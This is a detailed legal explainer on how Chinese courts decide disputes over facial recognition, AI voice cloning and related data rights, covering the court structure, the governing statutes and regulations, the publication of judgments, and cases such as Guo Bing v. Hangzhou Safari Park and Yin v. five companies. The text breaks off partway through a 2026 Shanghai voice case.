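# How Chinese courts decide disputes over AI and biometric systems

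## Chinese courts, AI rules and published judgments

Since 2019, Chinese courts have decided disputes over facial recognition at entrances, cloned voices and swapped faces, pictures and text produced by generative models, and the algorithms online platforms use for ranking, pricing and moderation. China has no general statute on artificial intelligence, so judges apply older, broader laws, chiefly the Civil Code, the data protection statute and the Copyright Law. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court (SPC), the country's highest court, issued its first national guidance on the subject. Most of the well-known rulings were made before then by courts far below the SPC.

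### The courts

China has four levels of court. Wu and Yang (2026), in *Missing Cases in China's Courts*, count 31 high courts, 402 intermediate courts and 3,204 basic courts below the Supreme People's Court (SPC). A party to a civil case can appeal once, to the next level up, and the judgment on appeal is final. After that, a party can only ask for a retrial, which courts grant sparingly. Few cases go beyond the first court. In 2025 the courts took in 21.7 million first-instance cases and about 1.8 million appeals, according to the SPC's annual work report to the national legislature, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026). A "landmark" AI ruling may well come from a basic court, with no higher court having reviewed it.

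Three internet courts, in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou, specialise in online disputes and hold most of their proceedings online. They are basic courts, and appeals go to intermediate-level courts in the same city. China Daily's *AI-related court cases surge in Beijing* (2025) reported that the Beijing Internet Court had concluded more than 245,000 lawsuits in the seven years since it opened in September 2018.

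Chinese courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party, which the SPC describes as "absolute" in its work report. Zhu (2026), in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II*, on the legal scholar Susan Finder's blog, describes the courts as a subsidiary part of the Party and state's system of governance. Judges are expected to carry out Party policy within the framework of existing law. Court presidents and division heads also supervise cases internally, and reviewed about 14.2 million in 2025. A dispute over a cloned voice is unlikely to draw a political instruction, but the judge who hears it knows what the SPC wants. In its 2026 work report, the SPC calls for both room for error in AI innovation and firm action against people who use the technology to harm others.

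### Interpretations, guiding cases and typical cases

A judgment binds the parties to it and nobody else. To steer other courts the SPC uses several instruments of unequal weight.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Weight in a lower court | Output in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial interpretation | The SPC, sometimes with the national prosecutors' office | Binding; judges can rest a judgment on it | 15 |
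| Guiding case | The SPC, after a vote of its adjudication committee | Judges should refer to it in similar cases | 20 |
| Reference case | The SPC, through a public database open since 2024 | Below a guiding case, above other cases | Over 5,300 entries in total, guiding cases included |
| Typical case | The SPC or a local court, often with other agencies | Persuasive only | 641 from the SPC |
| Opinions | The SPC | Policy on how to apply existing law | No count in the work report |

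The order of the three kinds of case follows Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2025 Year-End Supreme People's Court Typical Cases*. It cites Guo Feng, a former SPC judge, who calls guiding cases "de facto binding". He says a court should refer to a guiding case's summary of the rule when the facts and the law are similar. Typical cases have no official definition and no set ranking, but Zhang Jun favours them because they can answer a new problem quickly, while an interpretation takes a long time to draft. Local courts also put forward their own model cases. *Surge in AI-related court cases* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, in a 2026 dispute, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ruled for a worker whose employer had told him that AI could replace him, and presented its judgment as an exemplary case.

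None of these is precedent in the common-law sense. In England or the United States, a higher court's reasoning binds the courts below it because of the court's position, and later judges work out how far it reaches. In China, a case's authority comes from the SPC's separate decision to select, edit and publish it with a statement of the rule. A judge in Chengdu may follow a well-argued AI judgment from Beijing but has no duty to. Courts cite even a guiding case only as part of their reasoning, never as the legal basis for a judgment. Judicial interpretations do bind, but they are general rules set out in articles, closer to legislation than to case law. The September 2026 guidance took the form of opinions, which are legally the least binding of these instruments, though lower courts have good reason to read it closely.

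### What a claimant can rely on

Four statutes carry most AI disputes:

- The Civil Code, in force since 2021, protects personality rights: a person's rights in their name, likeness, voice, reputation, privacy and dignity. The person concerned can sue, and close relatives can sue on behalf of the dead.
- The Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021, governs the collection and use of personal data and treats biometric data as sensitive. Individuals can sue and regulators can fine. Prosecutors and certain approved bodies can bring public interest litigation, a suit on behalf of the many people affected.
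- The Copyright Law protects original works, and the author or other rights holder can sue.
- The Anti-Unfair Competition Law allows a business to sue another over dishonest practices, including the taking of data. Ordinary users cannot invoke it. In one case in the SPC's work report, a Jiangsu court awarded 30 million yuan, with punitive damages, against a defendant that had stolen data collections to build a product.

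The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content, data and AI services. Its rules, often issued jointly with other ministries, rank below the statutes. Regulators enforce these rules, and users can complain to the regulator about a breach.

- The recommendation algorithm rules (2022) oblige platforms to tell users that an algorithm is choosing for them and to offer a way to switch personalisation off. Some providers must also register their algorithms with the CAC, a step known as algorithm filing.
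- The deep synthesis rules (2023) cover tools that generate or alter media, such as face-swapping and voice cloning. Under Article 16, as Conventus Law explains, providers must add labels that do not disturb the user, and must keep logs.
- The generative AI rules (2023) apply to services open to the public in China. Providers must use lawful training data, respect other people's rights and act on illegal content.
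- The labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, set out how to mark AI-generated content.

The labelling measures add detail to duties already in the three earlier sets of rules, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*. They cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Technology's Legal Edge's *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (2025) lists the four agencies that issued them as the CAC, the ministries for industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. People can see or hear an explicit label, such as the letters "AI" on a picture or a distinctive rhythm in an audio clip. An implicit label is in the file's metadata, where software can find it. Anyone who posts AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool, according to Loeb &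 Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025), and the authorities for internet information, telecommunications, public security and broadcasting handle breaches.

Because officials enforce the CAC's rules, a breach does not by itself give a private person a claim. The rules are ministry-level regulations. The first article of the labelling measures, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives the Cybersecurity Law as their legal basis, and officials impose the penalties in them. None of the four sets of rules creates a right to compensation, so a claimant has to show that the defendant infringed a right set out in a statute. If someone posts an AI video of an actor without a label, the missing label is a matter for the CAC, and the actor sues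 over the use of his likeness. He would have much the same claim if the video had been labelled. The rules can still affect a case indirectly, because a judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care (its duty of care) can consider what the CAC required of it.

A comprehensive AI statute might change this, but China did not have one in late 2026. Chambers, the legal directory, had described a turn away from a standalone law and towards existing ones, but official language has since moved back towards one. In March 2026 the head of the national legislature promised more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). The State Council's legislative plan for the year, translated by National Law Review, refers to accelerating "comprehensive legislation". On 3 November an official of the state planning agency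 repeated the promise. Caixin's report on the remarks, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), noted that the country still had no unified national AI law. Three days later the legislature's standing committee passed a batch of statutes. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists one on public interest litigation by prosecutors, but no AI law.

### Fault, presumed fault and strict liability

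Finding the right statute is half of a claimant's task. The other half is proof, and Chinese law has three standards for it.

Fault liability is the default under Article 1165 of the Civil Code. The claimant must prove an infringement, harm, a causal link between them, and intent or negligence by the defendant. Where a statute presumes fault, the claimant must still prove the first three, but the defendant loses unless it proves it was not at fault. Strict liability does not require fault and applies only where a statute provides for it. Liability for defective products is the main example.

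The PIPL belongs to the middle group. Under Article 69, a company whose handling of personal data infringes someone's rights and causes harm must pay damages unless it proves it was not at fault (English text in Creemers and Webster, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021).

If a gym's database of members' faces leaked, a member suing under ordinary fault liability would have to prove that the gym's security was careless, even though nearly all the evidence would be on the gym's own servers. Under the PIPL, the gym would have to open its records and prove that it took proper care. Under strict liability, the gym could be liable even if it had taken proper care. An AI company's liability therefore depends heavily on how its system is classified. If a chatbot counted as a product, its developer would face strict liability, but if it counted as a service,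 the user would normally have to prove negligence. Fault matters less when a claimant wants something other than money, since a court can order a company to stop using a voice without finding that the company was careless.

### Which judgments the public can see

Chinese courts make judgments public in two ways. They can upload the text to China Judgments Online, the SPC's public website, or publicise the case themselves through a press conference or a list of typical cases.

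The website opened in 2013, and from 2014 the SPC required courts to upload their decisions, with exceptions for matters such as state secrets and cases involving minors. Uploads peaked at 19.2 million in 2020, then fell to 14.9 million in 2021, 10.4 million in 2022 and 5.11 million in 2023 (as of late December), according to an SPC statement translated in Pekingnology's *China's highest court defends restricting online publication of effective judgments* (2023). The SPC blamed the fall on poor searchability, harm to litigants' privacy, and the security risk of companies harvesting judgments in bulk. It also argued that the law entitles the public to access judgments but doesn't require courts to put them on a single website.

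Uploads have since partly recovered, rising 13.3% in 2025 to 10.98 million. Dividing that figure by the 36.2 million cases that Chinese courts concluded or enforced that year would not give a publication rate. More than 10 million of those cases were enforcement cases, in which a court collects on an earlier decision, and many others ended in mediation or withdrawal. A document uploaded in 2025 may also belong to a case from an earlier year.

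Wu and Yang describe a better method. Each division of a court numbers its cases consecutively through the year, so researchers can estimate the total from the published case numbers. If they find *k* judgments and the highest case number is *m*, the standard estimate of the total is *m* + *m*/*k* − 1. With 50 judgments and a highest number of 400, the estimate is 407 cases, of which the court published about 12%. Wu and Yang checked their estimates against 110 known totals and found median errors of 4.1% for criminal cases and 9.5% for civil and administrative cases. They estimate that courts published roughly 68% of criminal cases, 57% of administrative cases and 40% of civil cases from 2013 to 2018. Most AI disputes are civil cases. The published share dropped substantially from 2021. The estimates stop at 2022, before most of the AI rulings, and count a case as available even if only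 a partial record was online.

The reasons the record shrank are less clear. Liebman, Stern and colleagues argue in *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts* (2023) that courts manage what they disclose to shield themselves from criticism and raise their standing. They found that more than 600,000 criminal judgments disappeared from the site between 2020 and 2021, but the deletions seemed somewhat ad hoc and followed no consistent political pattern. Wu and Yang think political sensitivity may influence what courts withhold, especially in administrative cases, which often set citizens against government agencies. A company's challenge to a CAC penalty would be an administrative case. Some courts also began redacting judges' names and case numbers, and in January 2026 the SPC ordered them to stop (Caixin, *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings*, 2026).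 Without case numbers, outsiders cannot trace a ruling through its appeal or estimate how many other rulings are missing.

Most of the best-known AI rulings became public because a court thought them worth announcing. Courts pick cases with a clear lesson, and often release an edited summary instead of the judgment. They seldom publicise claims that settled or failed for lack of evidence. A run of publicised wins for claimants is a fair guide to what senior judges want other courts to do, but nobody can work out a success rate or a typical award from it.

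There is no public total of AI cases with which to compare the known ones. The Beijing Internet Court's vice-president told reporters in September 2025 that AI cases were "growing rapidly", but China Daily's account of the briefing includes no number. The Supreme People's Court's work report lists 908 disputes over data ownership and trading in 2025 and 915 over personal information, but neither figure is a count of AI cases. A dispute between two firms over a customer database could be in the first category without involving AI, while a suit over a cloned voice would normally be classified as a personality rights dispute and appear in neither.

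## Guo Bing v. Hangzhou Safari Park: facial recognition at the gate

China's first lawsuit over the commercial use of facial recognition concerned an annual pass to a zoo. In April 2019, Guo Bing, an associate professor of law in Hangzhou who studies data protection, paid Hangzhou Safari Park 1,360 yuan for a pass for himself and his wife. The park collected their names, identity card numbers and fingerprints, and took their photographs. Passholders entered by scanning their fingerprints.

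The park then switched to facial recognition. In July it texted passholders to tell them to activate face entry, according to *“人脸识别第一案”判决的法理分析*, a 2022 analysis of the case by Lao Dongyan, a criminal law professor at Tsinghua University. In October it shut down the fingerprint gates and warned that anyone who had not registered a face could not enter normally. Guo went to the park and found staff scanning visitors' faces with their phones. He told Sixth Tone, in *A Professor, a Zoo, and the Future of Facial Recognition in China*, that he had hoped for a public interest suit and had written to a friend in a prosecutor's office, who told him that prosecutors would need a very solid legal basis. On 28 October 2019 he sued on his own behalf in the Fuyang District People's Court, a basic-level court in Hangzhou.

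### Two judgments

The Fuyang court ruled on 20 November 2020. Both sides appealed, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court gave the final judgment on 9 April 2021.

| What Guo asked for | Fuyang court, 2020 | Hangzhou Intermediate court, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | 1,038 yuan | Upheld |
| Deletion of facial data, including the photograph | Ordered | Upheld |
| Deletion of fingerprints | Refused | Ordered |
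| A ruling that the park's notices on compulsory fingerprint and face entry were invalid | Refused | Refused |
| A finding of fraud | Refused | Refused |
| Deletion in front of a third-party witness | Not ordered | Not ordered |

The 1,038 yuan, about $158 at the time, consisted of 678 yuan for what Guo had lost under the contract and 360 yuan for travel.

Both courts started from the rule that a business may collect personal information from its customers if the collection is lawful, justified and necessary and the customers consent. They found that the park's collection of fingerprints met this test, since a notice on the premises told buyers that the pass required a fingerprint, and Guo bought it anyway and used his finger to enter several times. The collection of his photograph did not meet it because nobody had told him that the photograph was meant for facial recognition. In a statement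 translated by the South China Morning Post, the Fuyang court said that taking the couple's photographs "exceeded the legally necessary requirements" of a contract for fingerprint entry.

The appeal court put more weight on the nature of the data. It said that biometric information is closely tied to the person and that a leak can lead to discrimination or put someone's safety or property at risk. The court also ordered the park to delete the fingerprints because, as China Justice Observer's *China's First Facial Recognition Case* (2021) explains, the park had stopped using them at the gate and no longer had a reason to keep them. Guo's earlier consent did not entitle the park to hold the data indefinitely. This point applies more widely than any other in the two judgments, since it would cover any business that stops using a biometric system but keeps the database.

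### Why the courts kept to the contract

The park had agreed to let Guo in by fingerprint, and it breached that contract by switching to facial recognition without his agreement. The breach was enough to decide the case, so the courts did not have to rule on whether a zoo may require face scans.

This is partly because the dispute arose in 2019, before the Civil Code and the PIPL, and the courts relied mainly on older contract and general civil statutes. But they had some legal basis for going further. Lao points out that the Cybersecurity Law already required network operators to state why they were collecting personal data and to obtain consent. Guo cited that law, but neither court applied it.

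Guo's main claim also failed because the courts treated the case as a contract dispute. He wanted a declaration that the park's demand for face scans was invalid, which might have helped every other passholder. The courts held that he had never accepted the face-entry notice, so it was not a term of his contract and he had no direct legal interest in whether it was valid. A passholder who had registered a face would have been treated as having consented, since both courts treated going along with the fingerprint system as consent to it. Guo told Sixth Tone that he and the park had both accepted that there was an agreement on face entry, and that "only the court denied there was consent". Because the courts found no such agreement, they could avoid deciding whether the scans were legitimate and necessary.

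The courts also rejected his argument that the park had taken away his freedom of choice, noting that he could buy single tickets. Lao does not regard the two options as comparable, because single tickets cost 220 yuan a visit while the annual pass allowed unlimited entry. She argues that a real choice would have let passholders prove their identity another way, such as by showing an identity card to staff. She also argues that because staff could check cards at the gate, facial recognition was not necessary, and a slightly faster queue did not justify a database of faces.

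Commentators disagree about whether the appeal court found anything more than a breach of contract. Lee and Zhou (2025), in *FRT Regulation in China*, read it as holding the park liable for using Guo's facial data in its recognition system without his consent. Lao says that both courts found only a breach of contract and rejected the claim that the park had infringed Guo's rights. The passage she quotes from the judgment supports her reading. The park said it had never converted the photographs into recognition data, and the court did not find that the park had run Guo's face through the system. It ordered deletion because of the "possibility and danger" of harm to his interests in his facial features.

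Guo asked the Zhejiang High People's Court for a retrial, and it refused. No court ever decided whether the park's face-entry rule was lawful.

### The 2021 judicial interpretation

Less than four months after the appeal judgment, the SPC issued a judicial interpretation on facial recognition. Unlike the Hangzhou judgments, the interpretation binds every lower court. Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Rules Facial Recognition Without Consent Is Illegal* (2021) reported that SPC officials were concerned about how ordinary businesses used the technology. They complained about well-known stores that scanned shoppers to estimate their sex, age and mood for marketing, and about property managers who locked out residents whose faces the machine could not verify.

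The Supreme People's Court's *Provisions on Several Issues Concerning the Application of Law* (2021) took effect on 1 August 2021. They cover civil disputes between parties of equal legal status, which leaves out the police and other agencies exercising public power. The main rules are these:

- **Separate consent.** A business that relies on consent must get it for the facial data specifically. A customer's agreement to general terms is not enough.
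- **Forced consent.** Consent is no defence if the business made it a condition of a service that does not need facial data, bundled it with other permissions, or pressured the customer in some other way.
- **Residential gates.** If a property manager uses face scans as the only way in and a resident objects, the court must support the resident's request for another reasonable method.
- **Exceptions.** A business escapes liability if it was responding to a public health emergency, protecting public security in a public place under state rules, or reporting news in the public interest within reasonable limits. It must prove that the exception applies.

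CMS's *Chinese Supreme Court issues interpretation enhancing face information protection in civil cases* explains that a standard contract clause can also be invalid if it gives a company unlimited, irrevocable or freely transferable rights over someone's facial data. Successful claimants can recover reasonable legal fees, which matters when the financial loss is tiny. These rules did not help Guo, because the Supreme Court's interpretation does not apply to processing that took place before August 2021.

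A passholder in Guo's position would now have a better case, because the park made face registration a condition of entry and the forced-consent rule addresses that practice. The park could still win, though, since the rule exempts services that need facial data. Both Hangzhou courts accepted faster and more accurate entry as a good enough reason for biometric checks, and another judge could take the same view of necessity.

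The interpretation treats face scanning in hotels, shops, banks, stations and similar places as an infringement when it breaks laws or administrative regulations. Hotels are a harder case because, according to Lee and Zhou, some local governments require them to check guests' faces through systems linked to police databases, as part of real-name registration. A hotel can argue that it was carrying out a legal duty, for which the PIPL does not require consent. Lee and Zhou think it unclear whether hotels have the right to scan faces on that basis, but a guest who sued would be challenging a government policy as well as the hotel's conduct.

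### A resident's appeal in Tianjin

A resident soon won a clear victory under the residential rule. In *Gu Cheng v. Lanzhou Chengguan Property Services* (2022), a man living in a large apartment complex in Tianjin objected to a gate that opened only for registered faces. He had let the manager record his face when he moved in, but later complained several times that there was no other way into the building. The manager replied that the owners' committee had approved the system.

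The Heping District court dismissed all of Gu's claims because he had no evidence that anyone had leaked, altered or misused his data. It also accepted that the complex needed face scans for epidemic control. On appeal, Gu argued that the court had ruled on the wrong claim, since he had complained about the processing of his personal information and had never alleged a leak.

The Tianjin No. 1 Intermediate People's Court agreed and reversed the judgment on 18 May 2022. It did not find the gate itself unlawful. The complex was crowded and hard to secure, the owners and occupants had agreed to the system, and it had been useful during the pandemic. But a resident who objected was entitled to another method of entry, even if he had originally agreed to face scans and the owners' committee still supported the gate. The court found no evidence for the manager's claim that epidemic rules had required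 face scans.

The court gave the manager five days to delete Gu's facial data and provide another way in. It also awarded him the 6,200 yuan he had paid his lawyer. He did not get the written proof of deletion he had asked for, and the court refused to make the parent company jointly liable.

Gu therefore won the right to keep using the place without a face scan, which Guo had been unable to win. The court based this right on the Civil Code and the SPC's interpretation, and did not cite the Hangzhou case. The ruling covered only Gu, so the manager could go on scanning everyone who had not objected.

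### Stolen faces and the criminal law

Criminal courts have dealt with people who steal or trade facial data, which is different from a business openly installing a scanner. The leading example is the prosecution of Li Kaixiang, which the SPC released as Guiding Case 192 in December 2022.

Li worked for a technology company in Shanghai. In June 2020 he took code from an online forum and turned it into a phone app that supposedly rated the user's looks. Once installed, the app copied pictures from the phone's album to his server. It collected 1,751 photographs, according to Procuratorate Daily (2023). Li had also bought other personal records and shared them in online chat groups to show off. These came to about 81 million after investigators removed duplicates, according to the Xinmin Evening News (2021). Prosecutors in Shanghai's Fengxian district charged him with infringing citizens' personal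 information and attached a public interest claim to the criminal case.

The SPC's summary of the rule, reproduced in PKULaw's *最高人民法院关于发布第35批指导性案例的通知*, classifies facial data as "citizens' personal information" under the Criminal Law because a face can identify a particular person, alone or in combination with other information. The term covers both the facial information a recognition system processes and the data it generates. Someone who takes such information without consent or another lawful ground commits a crime if the circumstances are serious.

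The SPC also classed facial data as information that may affect a person's safety or property. The threshold for prosecution is generally 500 items of such information, compared with 5,000 for ordinary personal data. The guiding case carries more formal weight than anything in Guo's litigation. In June 2025, the SPC issued a set of model criminal cases on the subject. Cao (2025) reported in *Personal data breach made criminal offense* that one defendant in these cases had bought facial images of around 130 people online.

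### The 2025 measures

The rule on alternatives in the 2021 interpretation was written for homes. Since 1 June 2025, measures from the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security have extended the idea beyond homes. They cover commercial settings such as hotel check-in as well as gated communities, according to Biometric Update's *China’s supreme court releases facial recognition violation cases in crackdown*.

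Baker McKenzie's *New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology* distinguishes two kinds of system covered by the measures. Verification compares a face with one stored record to confirm a person's claimed identity, as at an entrance gate. Identification searches many records for a match. A business using either needs a specific purpose and sufficient necessity, and must choose the method that least affects people's rights. If another technology can achieve the same purpose, face scanning cannot be the only option. The business must give anyone who refuses a scan a reasonable and convenient alternative.

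Facial data should also stay on the scanning device unless the person separately consents to its transmission or the law provides otherwise. Before using facial recognition, a business must assess its effect on personal information. According to Bird & Bird's *What You Need to Know When Using Facial Recognition Technology in China?*, the business must keep the report for at least three years and repeat the assessment if the purpose changes or a serious security incident occurs. A business that stores facial data on 100,000 people must file with the provincial CAC office or a higher one within 30 working days of reaching that number. A large zoo or hotel chain could easily reach it, but the filing rule would not cover a single apartment block, where gates have produced much of the litigation.

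The measures give visitors like Guo the rule he wanted the Hangzhou courts to declare. Like the CAC's other rules, however, they do not by themselves give a visitor a claim for damages.

### Did the gates change?

There seem to be no published figures on whether face scanning at gates, shops and hotels has become less common, and the scattered reports are mixed. When a Sixth Tone reporter visited the safari park as a customer in April 2021, an employee first said annual passholders had to use facial recognition, then agreed to register the reporter without it. Vice's *Facial Recognition Is Running Amok in China* described a residential compound where a resident's protest led the managers to offer access cards and phones as alternatives.

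Other businesses continued to use facial recognition without the required consent. In 2025 prosecutors in Shanghai's Jiading district investigated two apps that used face matching to help half-marathon runners find photographs of themselves. The runners had not given separate consent, although the SPC had required it for four years. Procuratorate Daily (2026) reported that the platforms had deleted more than 600,000 photographs by March 2026.

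China Daily's *New rules to curb misuse of facial recognition tech* reported the SPC's totals when the interpretation came out: 1,678 privacy cases resolved from 2016 to 2020, and 10,059 criminal cases over personal information in the four years to June 2021. Neither figure separates out facial recognition cases. No study appears to have counted facial recognition judgments and their outcomes, and such a count would be hard to trust because so many civil judgments are missing from the public database.

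The evidence for Guo's influence comes mostly from outside the courtroom. His suit drew national attention to face scanning while lawmakers were drafting new rules, and he submitted his own proposals on the draft PIPL. One person quoted by Vice called him instrumental in promoting a Hangzhou proposal to stop property managers from demanding biometric data, and the city later adopted similar limits. State television and the SPC included his case among their ten leading cases of 2021. After the appeal, state media announced that people could now "bravely say no to facial recognition" (Shen, 2021, *China’s first facial-recognition lawsuit comes to an end with new ruling*).

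Guo was less impressed, and said at a university seminar five days after the appeal ruling that a judgment that only deleted his own data was "basically a waste of paper". He added that the case would have no impact if the park kept its policy, Sixth Tone reported. A commentator in the Xinmin Evening News (2020) had already written that the first ruling solved one man's problem. Lao goes further and argues that the judgments could weaken deterrence. Few customers will sue, because a year and a half of litigation over 1,038 yuan makes little sense for them. A company that loses only has to delete one person's records and pay modest compensation, so its sensible course is to continue the practice.

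The law moved in Guo's direction, but it is hard to say how much he influenced it. The legislature had passed the Civil Code before the first judgment, and a draft of the PIPL was already public. In March 2021, a few weeks before the appeal ruling, state television exposed shops that secretly scanned their customers, and prosecutors in several places responded. The interpretation also departs from the Hangzhou judgments on consent, so it is better seen as correcting them than extending them.

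Lao's argument about incentives is somewhat weaker now that claimants can recover legal fees. In Tianjin, the property manager lost on appeal and had to pay 6,275 yuan in legal and court fees, delete one resident's facial data, and give him another way into the building.

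## Yin v. five companies: a voice actor's cloned voice

Yin, a professional voice actor, found that several popular apps carried audiobooks and other works in her voice that she had never recorded. She traced them to a text-to-speech product that read out whatever users typed. The app behind it, Moyin Gongfang, sold the voice under the name "Moxiaoxuan", according to SHINE's *Voice actor compensated US$34,000 in China's first AI infringement case*. Yin sued five companies in the Beijing Internet Court, which ruled in her favour on 23 April 2024. It was China's first case on rights in an AI-generated voice, according to Cao's *Judges call for joint oversight of AI expansion* (2025).

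Yin's claim rested on the personality rights in the Civil Code. Article 1023 applies the rules on a person's likeness to the voice, with the necessary changes. The Code defines a likeness as an image by which people can identify someone, so a claimant like Yin has to show that people can identify her by the voice.

### From one recording to an app

The Beijing Internet Court described how the voice passed between the companies in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), its collection of eight typical AI cases. A cultural media company commissioned Yin to make sound recordings and owned the copyright in them. It gave the audio to a software company under a data agreement. The software company built a synthetic voice from only one of the recordings and sold it on another firm's cloud platform. The app company bought the product through a reseller and connected its app directly to it without altering the voice.

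According to ciplawyer.cn's *China's first AI-generated voice infringement case upheld* (2024), the app company said in its defence that it had obtained the voice lawfully from the software company, which said the audio came from the media company. The media company said it had worked with Yin and owned the copyright. If that copyright did not let it license a synthetic version of her voice, the companies further down the chain had no valid licence either.

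### Why the copyright did not cover the clone

The agreement between the two companies let the software company use, copy and modify the audio for commercial or non-commercial purposes, according to the SPC's summary, translated in National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025). But Yin was not a party to it. The Beijing court held that copyright in the recordings did not include a right to authorise AI use of her voice, and that the media company needed her informed consent for that.

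Similarly, under Article 1019 of the Civil Code, the copyright owner of a portrait, such as a photography studio, still needs the sitter's consent to publish it, for example on a billboard. The case for consent is arguably stronger with a voice clone, because the clone can speak sentences the actor never agreed to say.

The ruling does not rule out cloning under a licence that Yin herself had signed. Marks & Clerk's *China's First AI Voice Personality Rights Infringement Rulings and Implications* advises companies to get the speaker's permission separately for the original recording and for AI use. It is less clear whether a general clause in a recording contract, allowing use "in any technology", would count as informed consent to cloning. The decision in Yin's case did not depend on such a clause.

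### Could listeners tell it was her?

The court's test is whether the general public, or the public in a relevant field, can connect the synthetic voice with a particular person. Listeners have to be able to do so from three features:

- timbre, the quality that makes two voices sound different at the same pitch
- intonation, the way the voice rises and falls
- pronunciation style

The judges compared the AI voice with Yin's during the proceedings and found them highly consistent on all three. Because of this, and because the software company had used only Yin's voice to make the product, they concluded that an ordinary person could link the AI voice to Yin and so identify her.

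That conclusion is weaker than it looks as a finding about the public, because the judges knew whose voice they were listening for and had a sample of it. People using the app heard a voice called Moxiaoxuan and had no sample to compare it with. The court's summary does not mention any listener who had recognised Yin unprompted. When few people know an actor's name, the test as the court applied it seems closer to comparing two recordings than to establishing whether the public would recognise the voice.

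### Who apologised and who paid

| Company | Part in the chain | Apology | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media company | Owned the recordings and supplied the audio | No | 250,000 yuan, jointly with the software company |
| Software company | Built and sold the voice | Yes | 250,000 yuan, jointly with the media company |
| App company | Offered the voice to its users | Yes | None |
| Cloud platform operator | Hosted the sale | No | None |
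| Reseller | Ordered the voice for the app company | No | None |

The court found the media and software companies at fault because they had cloned the voice without lawful authorisation. It found no fault in the other three. The app company did not know that the voice was unlicensed, had paid a reasonable price and could reasonably rely on its supplier, according to a case summary that WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, published for a judges' forum.

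The app company still had to apologise because it had used Yin's voice without her permission, and an apology, unlike damages, did not require fault. The media company did not have to apologise because Yin had asked for apologies only from the app company and the software company. She had also asked for an order to stop the infringement, but the court considered it unnecessary because the companies had already withdrawn the products.

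The published accounts report the same court orders but differ on how many of the five companies infringed her rights. In the SPC's version, all five did. The Beijing court's summary attributes the infringement to the media and software companies and says only that the other three were not at fault.

The court awarded Yin 250,000 yuan (about $35,000), according to both WIPO and Cao. She had claimed 600,000. The court considered the circumstances of the infringement, the market value of similar products and how often people had played the voice, but the summaries do not show how it used these factors to reach the figure. The award was for economic loss, although she had also claimed for emotional harm. Nobody appealed, so no higher court has reviewed the reasoning. The SPC named Yin a typical case in May 2025.

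### A parenting expert's voice sells books

The Beijing Internet Court was stricter with a downstream business in a later case. In 2024, Li, a well-known expert on education and parenting, found videos promoting family education books sold by a culture company. The videos combined footage of Li's public talks and lessons with an AI voice very close to Li's own. A sales promoter had posted them, and Li sued the company.

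The court applied the three features from Yin, but it also considered the setting. Li was known for parenting advice, and the videos were selling parenting books, so viewers were more likely to make the connection. It was enough that listeners "within a certain range" could match the voice to Li. The videos also showed Li's face at length, so the ruling is little guide to whether the voice alone would have been enough.

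The court held the bookseller jointly liable with the promoter because it had commissioned the promotion under the platform's rules, profited from it and had the power to review the videos. The court said the bookseller should have foreseen the risk and checked for permission because Li's face and voice were so prominent. It ordered the bookseller to apologise and to pay Li's losses and reasonable costs, but did not publish the amount. Neither side appealed.

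The app company in Yin avoided damages and the bookseller in Li's case did not, although both had relied on someone else's work. The app company had less reason to suspect a problem, because a synthetic voice with an invented name looks like ordinary licensed stock. The bookseller could more easily have noticed that a famous expert was recommending its books, and it could have asked the promoter whether Li had agreed.

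### The actor who lost

Shi, another professional voice actor, sued in June 2024 over a voice package in a dubbing app and lost. The defendant's lawyer describes the case in *科技法治典型案例集*, a collection of 46 technology cases published by a Beijing municipal office. The ruling was not from Beijing, however. The facts and voiceprint scores match those of the "Meng Shuai" case, which a basic-level railway transport court in Chengdu decided in December 2024, according to Marks & Clerk's *China new ruling on non-infringement of personality rights by AI voice*.

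Shi said the app had cloned his voice and that his income had fallen sharply as a result. He asked for 70,000 yuan in economic losses, 5,000 for emotional harm and 4,500 in legal fees. His main evidence was an online voiceprint tool that rated the two voices 88.32% to 95.35% similar. The defendant said it had blended open-source and licensed material into a new voice, and it submitted a recording contract and a written authorisation. It also ran a man's voice and a woman's voice through the same tool, which rated them more than 60% similar.

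The court decided that the tool was too unstable to prove copying by itself. That concern was reasonable, but the defendant's experiment does not make a score above 88% meaningless. To judge how strongly such a score supports a finding of copying, the court would have needed to know how often two unrelated men score that high.

The judge then listened to both voices and found that the public could not link the package to Shi. The test was whether the general public could make the connection by ear, without technical help. The court found that Shi weakened the link between his voice and his identity by changing his delivery to suit each script. It added that without proof of infringement, people should tolerate a reasonable degree of similarity in synthetic voices. The court dismissed the whole claim, and neither side appealed.

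The contrast with Yin comes partly from the evidence, since the software company in Yin's case had plainly used her recording, while Shi never proved that anyone had used his. The Chengdu court also applied a harder test. The Beijing court would have accepted recognition by people in a relevant field, such as the producers who hire voice actors, and Shi had argued that such people knew his voice. Marks & Clerk reports criticism that a general-public standard would protect only celebrity voice actors, and that the court never said how much similarity is "reasonable". Even the lawyer who defeated Shi writes that courts could consider recognition within the industry when the claimant works with their voice.

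### Unknown speakers and missing training data

A Shanghai appeal ruling of 29 September 2026 was much more favorable to a little-known speaker. Wang, who did voice work through an app, learned from a friend that a company's online promotion seemed to use her voice. The company admitted that its own AI had generated the audio, but said it could not identify the source material because the employee responsible had left.

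Wang had a notary preserve the audio and obtained a forensic comparison with a new sample of her voice. Kankan News's *配音员声音被AI“偷”走，上海首例AI合成声音侵权案终审宣判* (2026) reports that the experts compared 28 measurements of formants, the resonances that help give a voice its character. The two voices differed by less than 10% on 24 of them.

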